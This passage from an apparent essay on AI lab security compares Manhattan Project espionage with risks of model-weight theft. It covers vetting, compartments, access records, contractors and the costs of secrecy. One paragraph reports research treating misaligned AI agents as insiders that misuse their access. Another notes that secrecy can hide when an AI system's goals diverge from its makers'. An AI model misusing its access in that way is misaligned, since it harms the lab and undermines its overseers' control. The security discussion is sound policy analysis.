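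A lab that received only a pass or a fail from a background check would be in the same position as Groves was with Fuchs. It needs to know what the investigators found and which doubts they could not resolve. But if investigators share these details with employers, someone could lose a job over a private check and might have even less chance to answer it than Oppenheimer had in 1954.

AI labs already rely on personal recommendations, a weaker form of secondhand vetting. According to Harris and Harris, researchers often recommend and hire people from their own social circles with little thought for security, much as Peierls vouched for Fuchs.

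*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) points out that many personnel security practices have little evidence behind them. Even careful vetting can't detect a plan to spy that someone has not yet formed, and A. Q. Khan probably had no such plan when the Dutch hired him.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns against refusing to hire people with ties to a rival state. It cites Qian Xuesen, whom the United States deported and who went on to lead missile research in China. AI labs would have much more to lose from such a policy. By one count that AI Frontiers cites, based on where researchers took their first degree, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China.

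Harris and Harris make the best case for suspicion. They say the Chinese government pressures people through relatives in China, first by limiting a relative's health care or career and later by seizing property or imprisoning family members. A loyal employee could give in to such threats, and no background check would predict it. But Harris and Harris also call Chinese researchers invaluable to American technology, and suggest expanding a program that helps the national laboratories hire foreigners into jobs with limited access.

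The warning about talent probably applies more strongly to AI than to missiles. China had to build up a missile program around Qian, while an AI researcher can join a competitor that already has chips and data. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that background checks could put careful labs at a disadvantage, because the people they reject would go to less careful ones. But Qian is only one case, and he was deported, which is much harsher than having his access restricted. A lab can usually keep a researcher while denying him access to the weights.

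### Compartments for methods and for weights

Compartmentalization limited what Greenglass, a machinist, could learn far more than it limited Fuchs and Hall, who worked on implosion itself. Algorithmic secrets are hard to compartmentalize for the same reason: senior researchers need to know such methods in order to combine them, and a lab can't stop them from remembering what they know. Unnamed researchers gave Harris and Harris their opinion that a single insight could let a rival train models ten times more efficiently, and said that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

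Weights are different because people can improve a model without being able to copy it. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on security levels, told AI Frontiers that most work at the labs does not require direct access to the full weights. The strictest controls therefore need to cover only small groups. A chief scientist may have no reason to access the weights, while a junior engineer who maintains the servers may be able to copy them. Labs that assume their senior people are the main risk could guard the wrong staff.

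When security is poor, an insider's rank can also stop mattering. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable model weights and take them out unnoticed. He did not know whether OpenAI had fixed the flaws.

A lab can also require two people to approve any use of the weights. The National Security Agency adopted such a rule for sensitive data after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its files. Groves had no equivalent protection for a bomb design that a physicist had memorized.

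Strict compartments would do more harm among safety researchers. People who study how AI systems fail need to see across projects, or they may miss dangers as the staff at Oak Ridge did. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that secrecy could make it harder to understand what an AI system is doing and to notice when its goals differ from its makers'. Labs therefore have reason to restrict copying of model weights but let findings about dangerous behavior circulate widely.

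Tacit knowledge gives labs less protection than it gave the bomb program. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that spies will have trouble stealing "research taste," the sense of which problems are worth pursuing, because people learn it by working with good researchers. But a competitor can hire someone who has it, and will usually trust that person enough to put them straight to work. The Soviets did not trust Koval and Seborer enough to do that.

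### Records, contractors and AI agents

Because its records were wrong, Los Alamos searched for two disks that had never existed. The need for accurate records carries over to AI labs with little change, and they can meet it more easily because their computers can automatically record who opens or copies a file.

Somebody has to follow up on what file records show, as nobody did with Wen Ho Lee's transfers. A lab that gives only a few dozen people access to its weights can investigate every unusual transfer, while one that gives access to thousands will probably start ignoring warnings. File records also miss spying that happens away from computers, such as someone hiding a recorder in a conference room.

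AI agents now have access much like an employee's. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that most insider-risk rules define an insider as a person and may not cover a model that misuses its access. Labs can record what an agent opens and copies, just as they do for people, but much of traditional vetting, such as questions about family and travel, doesn't apply to a model.

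Khan and Jessica Quintana both got their access through subcontractors. AI labs also depend on outsiders for chips, buildings and computing. Data-center operators told Harris and Harris that some components have no supplier outside China. Harris and Harris want cleared contractors to staff new data centers in remote places. This would reduce some risks, but Khan's case shows that clearing contractors works only if someone checks what each person sees.

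Ding was a Google employee, prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan was an OpenAI employee, and the most damaging wartime spies worked inside Los Alamos. Labs would therefore be wrong to treat contractors as the main danger. Wariness of contractors could also do harm if labs extended it to outside safety evaluators, who need access to sensitive information to do their job. A lab could then cite security to avoid independent checks. It would do better to agree in writing on what evaluators may see and to record what it shares with them.

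### Spies found years late

The atomic spies stayed hidden for years, and investigators found them using intelligence that a company doesn't have, such as decrypted cables. Harris and Harris therefore recommend that the government regularly tell labs what it knows about threats and quickly declassify useful information. This is one of their easier proposals to defend because it would not require the government to control any research.

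Late detection hurts AI labs even more than it hurt the bomb program. Stolen weights lose their commercial value so quickly that catching the thief after five years would punish him but protect little. OpenAI found the conference-room recorder within days, but the public hears first about the cases that companies solve quickly.

Harris and Harris go further, claiming that Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. Their evidence is mostly interviews with unnamed officials and researchers, which outsiders can't check. Nuclear programs have discovered spies late, so a lack of known spies is only weak evidence that a lab has none. But those late discoveries aren't evidence that any particular lab has been penetrated, and investigators who assume it has been may repeat the mistakes of the Wen Ho Lee case.

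### How much time secrecy can buy

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the importance of spying depends on how AI advances. The scaling hypothesis holds that present methods will eventually produce AI that transforms society if the models are large enough. If that is right, stolen ideas matter less, because a rival mainly needs chips and money. If progress instead depends on a few breakthroughs, one stolen idea could be as valuable as the implosion design.

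This argument makes sense for methods, but weights become more worth stealing as training costs rise, because a thief who copies the finished file avoids those costs.

Ord thinks Soviet spying shows why AI labs have to work on safety alongside everything else. Some people suggest that labs should instead build more powerful AI first and do most of the safety work just before it reaches human-level general intelligence. Ord considers this dangerous because rivals could be so close behind that a lab would have almost no time left for that work. He estimates that even a lab as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. Soviet intelligence had a summary of the MAUD report by September 1941, at about the same time as American scientists. It learned in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, about two years after an American team first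 isolated plutonium.

Ord concedes that the Soviets may have been unusually successful. They had invested heavily in spying, and many educated people in the West sympathized with communism. But he suggests that a belief in open technology could play a similar role today.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, is more hopeful about security. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a healthy lead over authoritarian states would give the United States the margin it needs to make AI safe, but that the country will lose this lead unless labs take security seriously very soon.

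Ord infers too quickly that losing an idea means losing the lead. The Soviets learned about implosion within months of its development but still had to build reactors and factories. AI labs whose methods were stolen could keep a similar lead if their rivals lacked chips. But if a rival stole a model's weights, the lab would immediately lose its lead in that model. The estimate of two months to two years may therefore be too pessimistic for methods and too optimistic for weights.

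His practical conclusion holds despite this objection. Labs can't know in advance which secrets they will lose, and even a lab with a real lead may use it to build faster. Aschenbrenner is also right that better security makes a lead more likely to last. A lab can both improve its security and do its safety research early.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which an AI race is most dangerous when competitors are hostile, know about each other's projects and are nearly level. Spying makes all three more likely. In a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a hostile competitor that is far behind may neglect safety because it sees no other way to win, so a smaller gap can sometimes reduce the danger. The essay still concludes that spying probably makes AI more dangerous overall, because it increases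 hostility. These models clarify the argument, but they aren't evidence of how real companies or governments would behave.

Secrecy also makes it hard for a lab to know whether it has a lead. American scientists raced to build the bomb before Germany, which had decided in 1942 against a major effort. *Are you really in a race?* uses this mistake to warn people in AI to check whether they are really in a race, and to be careful when others emphasize secrecy.

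### The harm that secrecy does

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) argues that secrecy can worsen an organization's decisions and destroy the trust that rivals need to cooperate. Groves believed the American monopoly on the bomb would last a long time. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard expected the Soviets to catch up much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing their case properly. By early 1946 President Truman had adopted Groves's view.

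Secrecy also misled the military's planners. Their January 1946 plan to attack 17 Soviet cities assumed 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

This lesson applies well to companies. An executive who decides what others may see can win an argument about safety by telling critics that they don't have all the facts. Boards and outside evaluators can correct the resulting mistakes only if the company shows them the evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe note, however, that secret talks sometimes allow leaders to make concessions that a hostile public would punish.

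Wellerstein warns that controls on information "don't go away fast" once they begin. In a passage that *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes, he suggests that secrecy may make sense if others are unlikely to discover the information independently, if its possible harm is large compared with its benefits, and if someone can effectively control it.

The weights of a dangerous model could meet all three conditions. Nobody will independently produce the same file, and a lab can keep it on a few guarded computers. Most methods fail the first condition because other researchers are likely to discover them independently. Before 1939, only two physicists had thought of a nuclear chain reaction based on neutrons. After news of fission became public, according to Ord, three more scientists or teams had the idea within about a week. AI researchers who read the same papers and use similar chips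 are also likely to have similar ideas. Findings about a model's dangers usually fail the second condition, because other labs and regulators could use them to prevent harm.

The most basic nuclear secret was that a bomb would work. Stalin authorized a Soviet project in 1942 but greatly expanded it after Hiroshima, according to Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023). AI labs can hardly keep this kind of secret, because they announce what their models can do in order to sell them.

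### Would a state-run project be safer?

Harris and Harris argue in detail for putting the most advanced AI research under government protection. They interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, lab researchers and data-center executives, and concluded that private labs can't defend themselves against a determined state. They argue that companies spend too little on security because investors reward speed, and that only a government has the intelligence to know what it is defending against and the legal power to vet people thoroughly. They add that new data centers take years to build, so waiting for a disaster could leave no time to build secure ones.

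They propose a partnership in which companies build the AI while the government supervises security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. They do not want officials to run the research, and most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could manage such fast-moving work from day to day.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, who has written about the harms of government secrecy, reaches a narrower version of the same conclusion in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He would leave low-risk models unregulated and require federal vetting and clearances only for work on the most dangerous ones. He thinks a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary.

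The Manhattan Project gives little reason to expect a state-run project to be secure. It had an army's powers, and spies still stole the implosion design. Its leaders had accepted some risks for the sake of speed. A government racing China would feel the same pressure, and Harris and Harris themselves call speed an imperative.

They also want the project to disrupt rival AI programs from the start, and they admit that this could escalate a conflict. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, news of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 sharply reduced American support for international control of the bomb. An American sabotage campaign could similarly damage any chance of an agreement on AI.

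A state-run project might also lose many of the people it needs. Los Alamos could recruit physicists to a remote mesa because the country was at war and nobody else was offering them comparable work. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers sent to rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. Harris and Harris reply that many AI researchers consider their work a calling and would put up with the inconvenience. Some probably would, but relying on that would be risky. A government could avoid much of this problem by requiring security clearances only for the small groups that can copy the weights of the most dangerous models and leaving everyone else where they are.
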